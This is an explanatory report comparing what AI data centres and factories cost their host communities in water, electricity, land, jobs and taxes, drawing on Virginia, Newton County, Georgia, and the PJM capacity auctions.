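# What AI data centres cost their host communities, compared with factories

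## What a data centre is and why it is compared with a factory

A data centre is a building or campus full of computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Email, card payments, video streaming and artificial intelligence (AI) depend on them. More than 4,000 data centres operate in the United States, and companies are planning or building another 3,000, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?* (2026).

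A company proposing a data centre makes much the same offer to the host community, meaning the town or county where the site lies, as one proposing a factory. It wants land, water and electricity, often with a tax concession, and offers investment, jobs and tax revenue in return. Economists also make the comparison. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) call a data centre "a factory for computation", which uses land, buildings, power, cooling, servers and specialised labour to produce computing, storage and network services. They add that it may create fewer permanent jobs than a traditional manufacturing plant that cost as much to build. Much of the local dispute over data centres begins with this concern about jobs.

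Most of the research on host communities is American. Much of it concerns Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and draws on *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the state legislature's audit body.

### How it works

Electricity usually comes in from a high-voltage line through a substation. Inside the building, it passes through switchgear (heavy switches and breakers), then batteries that supply power for the first moments of an outage, then distribution units that feed the racks. A rack is a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, stacked with computers called servers. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand outside for longer outages.

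The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use around 60% of a data centre's power on average, storage about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling's share varies most, from about 7% in an efficient modern centre to over 30% in an inefficient one.

Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. Chips compute by switching tiny currents on and off, and *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) attributes the heat to electrical losses inside the chips during this switching. The results leave the building as signals in a fibre-optic cable, which carry almost no energy. An aluminium smelter, by contrast, stores part of its electricity in the metal as chemical energy. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026) calculates that the eight servers in one AI rack, with eight processors each, together draw about 45 kilowatts. Other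 parts bring the total to about 47 kilowatts, practically all of which the rack gives off as heat, about as much as thirty household fan heaters running day and night. Ten years ago, a densely packed rack seldom drew more than 6 kilowatts.

Fans blowing cold air cannot easily remove heat this concentrated, so operators of AI centres are moving to liquid cooling, in which a coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and carries the heat away. The heat still has to leave the site. A cooling tower does this by evaporating water, while a dry cooler blows outdoor air over sealed pipes and evaporates none.

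The choice between evaporative cooling and dry coolers affects how much water and electricity a data centre needs from its host community. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated both systems with weather data from 57 cities. Evaporative systems could run without refrigeration machines almost all year in every climate zone if water entered the racks at 33 °C. Dry coolers could do the same only if the water entered at 49 °C. With cooler water, they need refrigeration on hot days, which uses extra electricity. A town that presses a developer to save water may therefore get a data centre that needs a larger power connection. Newer chips reduce this trade-off. Nvidia's Vera Rubin accepts water at up to 45 °C, and at that temperature dry coolers would suffice almost all year on about 77% of the world's land. However, warmer coolant makes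 the servers themselves use more power, which offsets some of the saving.

### Why a single campus has grown so large

A data centre's size is usually given in megawatts (MW), a measure of the rate at which it uses electricity. JLARC estimates that a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) puts the typical data centre of the past at 1–2 MW or less, whereas new requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 MW and can approach 1,000 MW. The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* gives 10–25 MW for a conventional centre and 100 MW or more for a large AI centre.

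Part of the reason is the chips, which use far more power per rack. The larger part is that training an AI model requires a very large number of chips to run as one machine. They must constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they are close together. Companies have also found that a campus of several buildings is cheaper to run and easier to extend than scattered buildings. Training does not need to be near its users, as a payment system does, so a developer can build the campus wherever there is land and power. This brings very large projects to rural counties that have never dealt with the industry.

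Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centre construction through satellite images and permits, estimates how much power the largest sites can draw. In its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest operating site in November 2026 is the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. The figures for both campuses cover only the computing hardware. For a company like Amazon, Epoch AI by default adds a fifth for cooling and other overheads, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW. The estimates are rough (about four in five fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value), and they describe what a site can draw, which is more than it draws most of the time. *AI Data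 Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) reports that some developers plan to exceed 10,000 MW, about the peak demand of Switzerland, though announced plans are weaker evidence than completed buildings.

### Owners, tenants and phases

A hyperscale data centre does the computing for one very large technology company, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. A colocation data centre belongs to a landlord who rents space to tenants, often 20 or more. The tenants bring their own computers and staff, and the landlord provides power, cooling and security. JLARC also counts "enterprise" centres, which banks and insurers run for themselves, but this group is shrinking.

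The categories can overlap, because a hyperscale company may lease a whole building from a third party. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a well-known site, and Anthropic as its user. This matters to a host community because the computers are often worth several times as much as the building. If a landlord signs the agreement with the town, the most valuable taxable property on the site may belong to companies that are not party to that agreement.

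Building a data centre is also very different from running one. One building takes about 12 to 18 months to construct, and companies told JLARC that about 1,500 people may work on it at the peak, compared with about 50 once it is running. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a brief from a research centre at George Mason University, criticises each side in the debate for quoting whichever of these numbers suits it. On a big campus the two phases overlap for years, since the full build-out can take five years or more and the first halls open while the last are still being built. Operators also replace most of their computers about every five years, so large purchases continue after construction ends. Factories have a construction phase too, so a fair comparison looks at both facilities in the same phase, which many public claims fail to do.

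### The critics' argument

Critics rarely set out their case as a formal argument, but it has a fairly stable shape:

1. A data centre takes more water, power and land than a factory that gives the same local benefit.
2. Neighbours and other utility customers bear part of that cost.
3. It returns fewer jobs and local purchases.
4. Its taxes do not make up the difference.
5. So a host should refuse it, or ask more of it than of a factory.

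Nearly all of this appears in *The Problem of Data Centers*, a campaigning toolkit from the AI Now Institute, an American research group. It describes heavy use of water and power, energy costs passed on to households, few permanent jobs and large losses of tax revenue, and it recommends local bans or restrictions and statewide moratoriums. Food & Water Watch (2026), an environmental campaign group, lists similar harms in its own case for a moratorium. Jake Higdon, writing in the online magazine *ProMarket*, reaches a milder conclusion. He wants governments to shield consumers from higher prices and to make data-centre investment serve the revival of American industry. The George Mason brief proposes charging the costs of power, water and land to whoever causes them, and otherwise leaving the choice to voters.

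Defenders of data centres mostly dispute the claim about taxes. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, argues that projects costing tens of billions of dollars can bring in much more tax than other development, while the companies use few public services. Officials in the Virginia counties with the most data centres made a similar point to JLARC, saying that fewer workers mean less demand on roads and schools. The small workforce that critics count as a failing is therefore part of the attraction for county finances. City Journal also cites research by Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti, who found higher wages, productivity and property values in counties that won large plants than in those that competed and lost. This is good evidence about large plants, but it is doubtful that it applies to data centres, which, as Alvarez and colleagues point out, use labour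 and power differently from traditional manufacturing.

The first premise depends on what "the same local benefit" means. If it means jobs, the claim that a data centre takes more for the same benefit follows almost directly from its small staff, and a critic who adds that it has few jobs is counting one fact twice. If it means tax revenue, the claim depends on local tax rates and on any abatement (a reduction or exemption granted to attract the investment), so it may be true in one county and false in another. The conclusion also requires that the land, water or grid capacity has a better use that someone will actually take up, which economists call its opportunity cost, because turning away a data centre does not by itself bring in a factory.

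### More per what?

Even when people agree on the facts, whether a data centre uses "more" than a factory depends on the unit of comparison. For example, a hypothetical data centre campus costs $10 billion, draws 300 MW, uses 100 million gallons of water a year, covers 500 acres, employs 200 people and yields $20 million a year in local tax. A hypothetical factory costs $1 billion, draws 30 MW, uses 50 million gallons of water a year, covers 250 acres, employs 1,000 people and yields $5 million a year in local tax. The table gives the campus's use of each resource as a multiple of the factory's.

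| Unit of comparison | Power | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per site | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Per dollar invested | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Per permanent job | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Per dollar of local tax | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An opponent can truthfully say that the campus uses fifty times as much power per job, while its developer can point out that it uses a fifth of the water per dollar invested. People in real disputes also choose the measure that suits their side. The AI Now Institute, for example, uses jobs per megawatt, which is about the harshest measure for data centres. It cites a report by a utility, Indiana Michigan Power, according to which data centres create 100 times fewer jobs than other industries for the power they use.

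Data centres look best when compared with factories per dollar invested, because their computers cost so much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion for each 1,000 MW of server power, of which $30 billion buys computing hardware. Little of that $30 billion stays in the county where the hardware is installed, so investment is a poor measure of local benefit. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) calls an AI-focused data centre ten times as capital-intensive as an aluminium smelter. If that means capital per megawatt, a campus and a smelter with the same power draw would be equal per site, but the campus would look ten times better per dollar invested.

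If a town is short of one resource, it probably makes sense to measure the benefits per unit of that resource, such as tax revenue or jobs per gallon where water is scarce, per acre where land is scarce, or per megawatt where the grid is full. JLARC gives the example of a 150-acre site with poor road and rail links but a high-voltage line nearby. A manufacturer would struggle there, but a data centre might be the best use of the site.

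Comparisons with households can also mislead. JLARC equates 18 MW with 4,500 homes, or 4 kilowatts a home, while Epoch AI equates 1,000 MW with around a million homes, or about 1 kilowatt a home. One may use peak demand and the other average demand, but Epoch AI's ratio equates the same campus with about four times as many homes as JLARC's does.

The other side of the comparison moves as well, since factories differ enormously among themselves. Three kinds are useful to keep in mind:

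- A car plant employs many people on an assembly line and buys parts in bulk, often from suppliers who set up nearby. It is what most people picture when they hear that a town has "won a factory", and it is the hardest comparison for a data centre on jobs. On power, one of the smaller data centres recently built in Virginia roughly matches a mid-sized car plant, and the large ones far exceed it.
- A chip plant, which makes the processors themselves, is extremely expensive to build and rinses its silicon wafers over and over with purified water. A data centre looks much less unusual beside it on water or capital.
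- An aluminium smelter passes huge currents through molten material to separate out the metal. The IEA finds that AI-focused data centres can draw as much electricity as smelters, though they cluster far more tightly. Anyone who objects to a data centre purely for its demand on the grid ought to object to a smelter too.

### The host and the region

The second premise combines two groups of people who may live far apart. People near the site bear some of the burdens. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list pressure on water, changes in land use, and noise, including the continuous hum of cooling equipment that residents near some sites report. Electricity costs are spread more widely, because a utility recovers what it spends on new power stations and transmission lines from customers across its whole territory.

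In Virginia, data centres could raise electricity bills far from the places that collect tax on them. Loudoun County has about half of the state's data-centre industry and collects property tax on it. The main utility, Dominion Energy, serves much of the state. JLARC found that data centres were paying their full cost of service in 2024, but it expects their growing demand to raise costs for all customers. A household in a county with no data centre would then pay more and receive none of Loudoun's tax revenue. Other parts of the state also gain, because some builders and suppliers come from there.

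A project can therefore be a good deal for its host and a bad one for the region, or the reverse if a county gives up the tax revenue and the construction wages go to workers who live elsewhere. The body that votes on the project usually controls only some of these effects. A county board can decide where a building goes and how much noise it may make, but state regulators generally set electricity rates. Brookings' *The local implications of data centers for rural communities in the US* (2026), which summarises a meeting of officials and researchers, notes that local governments have limited authority over the effects on prices and resources that their residents live with.

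## Water: yearly use, peak demand and who pays for the pipes

A data centre can use little water over a year but a great deal on a hot day. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a source, which for most American data centres is the local drinking-water supply. Consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates, while the rest goes to a sewage works. The peaking factor is the highest daily use divided by the average daily use. Consumption matters most to a river or reservoir in a drought, but the highest daily use determines how big the treatment plant, pumps and pipes have to be.

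### How cooling uses water

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes up to three loops that remove heat from a data centre. In the first, air or liquid carries heat away from the servers. A heat exchanger then passes the heat to a second loop, which usually contains water cooled by an electric chiller (a large refrigeration machine). A third loop carries the heat outdoors, and the site's water use depends mainly on how this loop releases it.

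In a cooling tower, warm water falls as a spray while air rises through it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest before it returns to the building. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator regularly drains some to the sewer and tops up the tower from the mains. A dry cooler cannot cool water below the outdoor air temperature, so on hot days the operator has to run the chiller or spray water into the incoming air. This spraying, called evaporative assistance, may operate for only 5 to 15% of the year.

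Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, but the term can mislead because a closed loop around the servers can still pass its heat to an evaporative system outside. The Data Center Coalition's *Data Centers and Water Use*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade association, describes a closed loop as one that reuses its first filling without needing more. That is true of the pipes around the servers. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW centre takes about as much water as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. But Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, has closed-loop liquid cooling and has still secured 8 million gallons a day for the hottest weather. A centre does save water if its outdoor loop is also closed and dry. Georgia Water Planning, a state programme, puts closed-loop requests around Atlanta at 5,000 to 50,000 gallons a day, against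 as much as 9 million for evaporative cooling. A town therefore needs to ask how the building will get rid of its heat on the hottest day of the year.

Dry cooling saves water but usually uses more electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites company statements that evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35% compared with dry cooling when the grid is under most strain in summer. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same range to the power used for cooling alone, which would make the effect on the whole site much smaller. The difference in electricity use also narrows over a full year. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry site needed 6 to 10% more electricity than its evaporative site for the same computing. In a Californian case that Akinade and colleagues cite, switching to dry cooling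 saved 3.4 million gallons of water a month and raised total costs by only 0.7%.

The operator can probably afford to save water by using dry cooling. The harder problem is that dry cooling needs extra power on hot afternoons, when everyone else is running air conditioning. Southern Nevada has accepted this trade-off and banned evaporative cooling in new developments. Dry cooling also moves some water use to power plants, though these are often outside the host community and seldom use drinking water. Chips that accept warmer coolant would reduce the extra power demand.

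### The highest day

Han and colleagues find that data centres evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw from public systems, against about 12% for public water users on average and around 20% for manufacturing. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) reports a median of 74% across 36 facilities, although individual sites ranged from 10 to 94%. A factory returns most of its water, which a town downstream can use again. But it also needs far more sewage capacity per gallon, which critics tend to leave out of the comparison.

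The other difference is the peaking factor. Most customers have a factor between 1.5 and 2.5, and a data centre with cooling towers that run all year is near the top of that range. In The Dalles, Oregon, the part of the network dominated by Google's towers has a factor of 2.2. The factor is much higher with evaporative assistance. At one Iowa site, water use in the busiest month was 4.3 times the monthly average, and Han and colleagues estimate from this a daily factor of at least 6.45. Data centres in one Virginia utility's area reached a factor of 10 in 2024. The factor for Northern Virginia as a whole is only about 3.5 to 3.7, because its data centres have different cooling systems and do not all peak together.

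A Microsoft site in Wisconsin is expected to use an average of 23,000 gallons of water a day, or about 8.4 million a year, but its requested capacity is 700,000 gallons a day. That is about 30 times the average, a ratio known as the peaking factor. At the full rate, the site would use a year's water in 12 days. The request probably includes a safety margin, so the real factor may be lower, but the utility has to plan for what it has agreed to supply.

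A hypothetical factory that uses 300,000 gallons on an average day, with a peaking factor of 1.5, would use thirteen times as much water over the year as the data centre but need only 450,000 gallons a day of capacity. Han and colleagues put the cost of new capacity at $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day. At the low end, the data centre's share would cost $7 million and the factory's $4.5 million. If both paid an assumed price of $5 per thousand gallons, the factory's bills would come to about $550,000 a year and cover its share in roughly eight years, ignoring running costs. The data centre's bills would come to $42,000 a year and take more than 160 years to cover its share. A utility that has to build capacity for a customer like the data centre will therefore lose money if it charges mainly by the gallon and doesn't also charge for the capacity.

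The utility needs to know how many gallons a site will use on its highest day and whether existing spare capacity can cover it. A high peaking factor is not necessarily a problem, because an operator who stops using water in winter raises the factor without increasing its use on the highest day.

### New capacity by 2030

Han and colleagues estimated the national requirement from water and electricity figures in the 2024 sustainability reports of five hyperscale and seven colocation companies, which account for about 86% of the hyperscale computing load in the United States and 22% of the colocation load. They multiplied water use per unit of electricity by forecasts of growth, then applied a peaking factor of 4.5 to the daily average to get the capacity needed. In their high-growth case, data centres would withdraw 402 million gallons on an average day in 2030 and need capacity of about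 1,809 million gallons a day, about 1,450 million more than the 357 million needed in 2024. In the low-growth case, the increase is 697 million. For comparison, New York City's whole supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day.

At the cost range above, which comes from 17 water projects, the new capacity would cost $7 billion to $58 billion. If water use per unit of computing fell by 10% a year, the capacity needed would drop to 227 million to 604 million gallons a day, at a cost of $2 billion to $24 billion. Over a full year, however, data centres in 2030 would account for only 0.6 to 1.1% of withdrawals by public water systems and 4 to 7% of consumption, even without efficiency gains.

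These estimates are rough. They are proportional to the peaking factor, which is based on a handful of sites, and a peaking factor of 3 would cut every estimate by a third. The researchers acknowledge that some of the capacity already exists, so the valuation is not a forecast of spending. It still gives a useful order of magnitude, around $10 billion nationally, which is less than a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates a single 1,000 MW campus costs to build. The companies can clearly afford the pipes, so the cost to a host community depends on whether it makes them pay.

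Some technology companies help pay for water infrastructure. One gave $25 million for water and sewage works in Leesburg, Virginia, to secure about 640,000 gallons a day, and another has pledged up to $400 million in Louisiana. In Indiana, by contrast, the state is helping to finance a project costing more than $1 billion that will supply Meta's Lebanon campus and its neighbours.

New water supplies can also take years to arrive, even when there is money to pay for them. Lebanon's full supply will not arrive until 2031, and finding and developing a new source can take 20 years. According to one Virginia county's own records, raising a data centre's allocation from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit supply to the surrounding area and impair other development there. The area would lose those opportunities even if the developer paid for every pipe.

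The burden depends heavily on the size of the host's water system. Akinade and colleagues divide the water a site would evaporate on its peak day by the most its utility can deliver in a day. Across ten American sites, the share ranges from 0.2% in Henderson, Nevada, to 134% in Lebanon. It is only about 2% in Northern Virginia, despite the region's many data centres, because three large utilities serve the area. The Lebanon figure compares the campus's eventual demand with the town's present capacity, and it falls to 25% when the planned new supply is used instead. The index leaves out water that a site sends to the sewer, so it understates the load on the pipes, which still have to deliver that water.

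### Factories across the country

Data centres' yearly water use compares well with that of factories. The Data Center Coalition cites estimates by Bluefield Research, a market research firm, that data centres used about 39 billion gallons in 2025, against 59 billion for the semiconductor industry and 533 billion for food and drink. The gap with chip plants may not last, because Han and colleagues forecast that data centres will use 80 billion to 150 billion gallons in 2030 if water efficiency stays at its 2024 level. Alvarez and colleagues find that public water withdrawals rise in counties that gain data centres.

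National totals are a poor guide to one site's effect on its town, and the published figures for individual sites seem to conflict. According to the Data Center Coalition, JLARC found that 83% of Virginia's data centres use no more water than a large office building. WSB-TV, an Atlanta station, reports the same study's figure for such a building as just under 7 million gallons a year. Cooley and Shimabuku, of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, collected withdrawal figures for 65 facilities and found that 91% used more than a large American office building. The median facility withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, almost seven times the office average, and the largest withdrew 3.9 million gallons a day.

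Both findings can be true. The two office figures nearly agree, so the difference probably lies in which data centres each study counted. Cooley and Shimabuku's figures come mainly from Google and Microsoft reports, include sites outside the United States, and may in some cases cover whole campuses. They are a better guide to a new hyperscale proposal than to the average existing data centre. Comparing yearly use with an office's is also weak for planning because it leaves out peak demand. The Wisconsin site would use only slightly more water in a year than JLARC's office building. But an office using 7 million gallons a year with a peaking factor of 2 would need about 38,000 gallons on its highest day, and the Wisconsin site asked for eighteen times that.

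### Newton County, Georgia

Newton County, east of Atlanta, allows a more direct comparison because two Meta data centres, a Takeda drug plant and a planned Rivian electric-car plant all depend on the same water system. The county's *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024) estimates their demand. The table shows the lower set of estimates, which draws on recent meter readings, in millions of gallons a day.

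| User | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Meta data centres | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Takeda drug plant | 0.30–0.60 | 0.30–0.60 | 0.30–0.60 |
| Rivian car plant | 0.06 | 0.37–1.17 | 2.00–4.10 |

The lower Rivian figures assume that the plant takes as much recycled water as possible. They are all projections, which the county made after Rivian had indefinitely delayed construction. The 2.00 for 2035 is also a peak-day figure, so the plant's average would be lower. Even so, the car plant would be by far the biggest user of the three. In 2022, the water authority's director told a regional council that Rivian's first request was more than the utility could provide (Craw, Feldman and colleagues, 2023, *Meeting Summary*). A public comment in Georgia EPD's *Public Comments and EPD Responses on Proposed Modifications* cites a planning review that put the plant's use at 4.7 million gallons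 a day.

In the best-known account of the county, *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* (*New York Times*, 2025), Tan quotes the authority's director as saying that Meta uses about 10% of the county's daily water. The county's plan implies about 2% of a total of at least 17 million gallons a day. The county also supplies several towns and a neighbouring county, so the director may have meant only the water his authority distributes. Tan also reports that Newton County is on course for a water deficit by 2030. This matches the plan's high-demand cases, but in the low case average demand stays within the permitted supply until about 2045.

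In a separate problem, wells failed for families near the Meta site. The trouble began during construction, and the families suspect that the building work put sediment into the groundwater. According to Meta's study, an effect on the groundwater supply is unlikely, and the local development authority says the cause is unknown.

Federal taxpayers have financed most of the recent expansion. A $212.8 million grant covers nearly all of a $216.4 million programme, according to The Covington News' *Newton County receives $212 million grant to renovate water and sewerage systems*. The works include the main treatment plant and a recycled-water plant to serve Rivian. The water authority had already spent about $50 million on infrastructure to attract large industry. Households are paying too. Tan reports that water rates will rise by 33% over two years, compared with about 2% in a normal year. None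 of these accounts divides that increase between Meta, the factories, new housing and inflation, so they don't show how much of it the data centres caused.

Yearly water use in Newton County gives the critics little support. The data centres use about as much as the drug plant and much less than the car plant would. They may also strain the sewage system less than the factories would, because the county names the disposal of treated wastewater as its tightest limit, and water that evaporates never reaches the sewage works. The plan gives no peak figure for Meta. If its two centres had the peaking factor of 4.5 that Han and colleagues assume, they would need about 1.8 million gallons on the highest day. That would be 8% of the county's total peak, compared with 2% of its average use.

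The next round of projects is the larger worry. Tan reports that nine companies had applied to build data centres in the county by mid-2025, and that some wanted as much as 6 million gallons of water a day. The county is spending $125 million to add 14.5 million gallons a day to its treatment plant, and one request of that size would take two fifths of the addition. But smaller requests are possible. Amazon told WSB-TV that its project in Covington, the county seat, will use water for cooling during only 6% of the year, and that it is paying for a recycled-water system there.

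### Tax per gallon

Andy Masley, a blogger who has written at length on AI and water, argues that this is ordinary industrial water use. Data centres consumed about 0.04% of America's freshwater on site in 2023. In his view they call for planning, as a car factory does, but not for special alarm. He adds that a dry region should prefer them to other industries because they pay so much more tax per gallon. His main example is Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. Golf courses there use about 29 billion gallons a year, while all the data centres in the state use 905 million, and he calculates that the data centres yield fifty times as much tax per gallon.

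Masley's argument about yearly volume is sound, and the Newton County case supports it, though he writes as if the Rivian plant were already drawing water. His tax argument is weaker, partly because it compares data centres with golf courses, a comparison that easily favours data centres. A town choosing between a data centre and a factory needs to know how much tax the factory would pay relative to the water it uses. Masley also calculates that replacing Arizona's golf courses with data centres that use the same amount of water would raise $42 billion a year, but this would require about thirty times as many data centres as the state has, and enough power to run them all.

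Tax per gallon is also based on water use over a whole year, but where treatment plants and pipes are the bottleneck, the scarce resource is capacity on the day of highest demand. The hypothetical campus compared with a factory earlier pays 20 cents of local tax for each of its 100 million gallons a year, and the factory pays 10 cents for each of its 50 million. If the campus uses 6 times its daily average on its highest day and the factory uses 1.5 times its own, the campus needs about 1.64 million gallons a day of capacity and the factory about 205,000. For each gallon of daily capacity, the campus then pays about $12 a year and the factory about $24, so the campus's two-fold lead is reversed. A fifty-fold lead like the one over golf courses would survive this correction.

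Masley also argues that a large new customer can lower everyone's unit costs by spreading a utility's fixed costs over more water. This works if the utility has spare capacity and the customer buys steadily, but not if the utility must build extra capacity that it will use on only a few hot days. West Des Moines Water Works in Iowa reached this conclusion about peak demand in 2022, when it said it would consider further data centres only if they showed they could greatly reduce their peak use.

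Tax per gallon is a reasonable measure for a place like Phoenix, where total water supply is the constraint. Tax per gallon of peak capacity is better for a small town with a full reservoir but an undersized treatment plant. Neither measure is much use if the county has waived the tax.

### Cerrillos and what remains undisclosed

Outside the United States, disputes have concerned drought as well as pipes. Google's planned data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, is one of the most contested. An environmental court partly overturned its permit in 2024. That is the latest step Akinade and colleagues report, and on their account the project has no settled approval. In Uruguay, Google had planned a centre that would take about 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, but it changed the design to air cooling after public opposition and the country's worst drought in seventy years.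 A developer can evidently give up evaporative cooling when it has to, though the centre then uses more electricity.

Residents often cannot find out how much water a project will use. In The Dalles, a city of 16,000 people, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons in 2021, about a quarter of the city's water. The city sued a local newspaper to keep such figures from the public, claiming they were a trade secret, and Google funded the lawsuit (Fortune, 2026). Citizens' groups have also sued over water records in South Carolina and Wisconsin. In Georgia, WSB-TV found that non-disclosure agreements cover many of the deals, so residents have to trust the companies' promises to pay for upgrades. A Georgia environmental group found one way to get water figures, because a project large enough to need rezoning must state its water use in a regional planning study.

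Most operators publish only a yearly total, often for the whole company. They seldom report a single site's highest daily use, reserved capacity or type of cooling, and the sources that Cooley and Shimabuku used did not give the size of the facilities. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether a site with a low total is efficient, small or half empty. Cooley and Shimabuku acknowledge that factories also publish little about their water use, so a fair comparison of peak demand is usually impossible from public records. A host community can get the numbers before it votes by requiring the application to state the amount of water requested for the peak day and the cooling design.

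## Electricity: when a new large user raises other customers' bills

A household's electricity bill pays for the energy itself, the power stations needed to meet peak demand, and the lines that connect power stations to customers. Most of the cost of power stations and lines is fixed, so the utility has to recover about the same amount each year however much electricity people use. A large new customer adds to these costs but also helps pay them, so other customers' bills can go up or down.

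### How bills rise and fall

Suppose a utility has $500 million a year of fixed costs and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on household bills, so the utility must charge 5 cents per kWh to cover its fixed costs. A new data centre then adds 2 TWh a year, a steady draw of about 230 MW. If the equipment needed to serve it costs $60 million a year, the utility spreads $560 million over 12 TWh and the charge falls to 4.7 cents. If the equipment costs $200 million a year, the charge rises to 5.8 cents. A household using 10,000 kWh a year would save about $33 in the first case and pay about $83 more in the second. The charge would stay the same if the equipment cost $100 million a year, because each new kWh would add 5 cents of fixed costs, equal to the old average.

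Utilities usually have to build before the customer arrives, so the effect on other customers' bills depends heavily on whether the expected demand appears. If the utility takes on the $60 million a year and the data centre never opens, everyone else pays 5.6 cents per kWh. Other customers gain only if the data centre uses more than 1.2 TWh a year, which is 60% of what it promised.

The example leaves out the cost of the energy itself. Many American utilities buy energy in a wholesale market, where the most expensive power station needed at any moment sets the price for all the others. Extra demand brings more expensive stations into use, which raises the price for every buyer, including those whose own demand has not changed. In the $60 million case, other customers save a third of a cent per kWh on fixed costs, so a wholesale price rise of $3.33 per megawatt-hour (MWh, or 1,000 kWh) would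 cancel the saving.

Reserve capacity can become more expensive in the same way. Some grid operators hold auctions in which they pay power stations to be available in a future year, and all the winners receive the same price. The operator uses a forecast of demand to decide how much capacity to buy, so bills can rise because of data centres that haven't been built yet.

### Household prices from 2015 to 2024

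Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) conclude in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centres modestly lowered US household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Their method deserves a close look because Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and utilities gain from growing demand.

Developers look for places where they expect power to stay cheap, so a simple comparison of states could wrongly suggest that data centres lower prices. To avoid this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that influences where data centres go but should not otherwise affect electricity prices. They chose the length of highway that the 1947 interstate plan gave each state, because fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centres tend to follow the cables. They then compared states within the same region, adjusting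 for population, economic output and household electricity use.

In the researchers' main estimate, a 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowers the average household electricity price by about 0.4%. Capacity in the average customer's state grew by 160% from 2019 to 2024, which they calculate left prices 6% lower than they would otherwise have been. Average electricity prices still rose by 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, slightly less than the researchers' measure of general inflation, but they claim prices would have risen faster without data centres.

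The highway plan is a weak instrument, because it predicts the location of data centres only loosely. Its F-statistic, which measures the strength of that prediction, is 7.9, and economists often look for at least 10. A method designed for weak instruments still rules out a price increase, but it gives a wide plausible range for the effect of doubling capacity, from a 1.4% to a 12.1% price cut. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the F-statistic is 21.6, and the estimated effect is only half as large. Applied to the same growth in capacity, that estimate gives a price reduction of a little under 3%, so the 6% figure looks too high.

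The highway plan also never changes, so the researchers can't use it to compare each state with its own past. They must instead compare states within a region, and a state with more highway might have cheaper electricity for some other reason, such as more open land for wind farms. Reassuringly, the estimate stayed about the same when they controlled for new wind, solar, gas and storage. Comparing changes within each state without the instrument gives an effect close to zero.

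The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. In utility accounts covering 69% of American retail electricity sales, costs rose more slowly than demand, as they do in the $60 million case above. Household prices also tended to be lower where businesses and factories used more power, which is evidence against households widely subsidising large users in those years.

### PJM's capacity auctions

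PJM Interconnection operates the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, including Virginia. It normally buys reserve capacity three years ahead, at a price per megawatt per day. The price rose from $28.92 for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, and it has been at least $325 in the three auctions since, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator. A cap held down the prices in those three auctions. Without it, the latest auction would have cleared at $554.72, according to Techstrong.it, a technology news site.

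Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates that existing and forecast data centres added $29.4 billion to these costs over the last four auctions, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total, according to Utility Dive, a trade news site. In the latest auction, they added $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total. Much of the cost comes from expected demand. Utility Dive reports that data centres that did not yet exist accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction.

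Data centres pay capacity charges too, so other customers bear only part of the $29.4 billion. The figure also leaves out whatever data centres contribute to the fixed cost of the network. Capacity is only one part of the bill. Utility Dive (2026) reports that in the first seven months of 2026, the capacity cost attributed to data centres was $10.48 per MWh (about 1 cent per kWh), or 9% of the wholesale cost of power. The total wholesale cost was about $37 per MWh higher than a year earlier, so data centres' effect on capacity charges can explain at most 28% of the increase. The monitor says data centres also raised energy and transmission costs, which these figures do not include.

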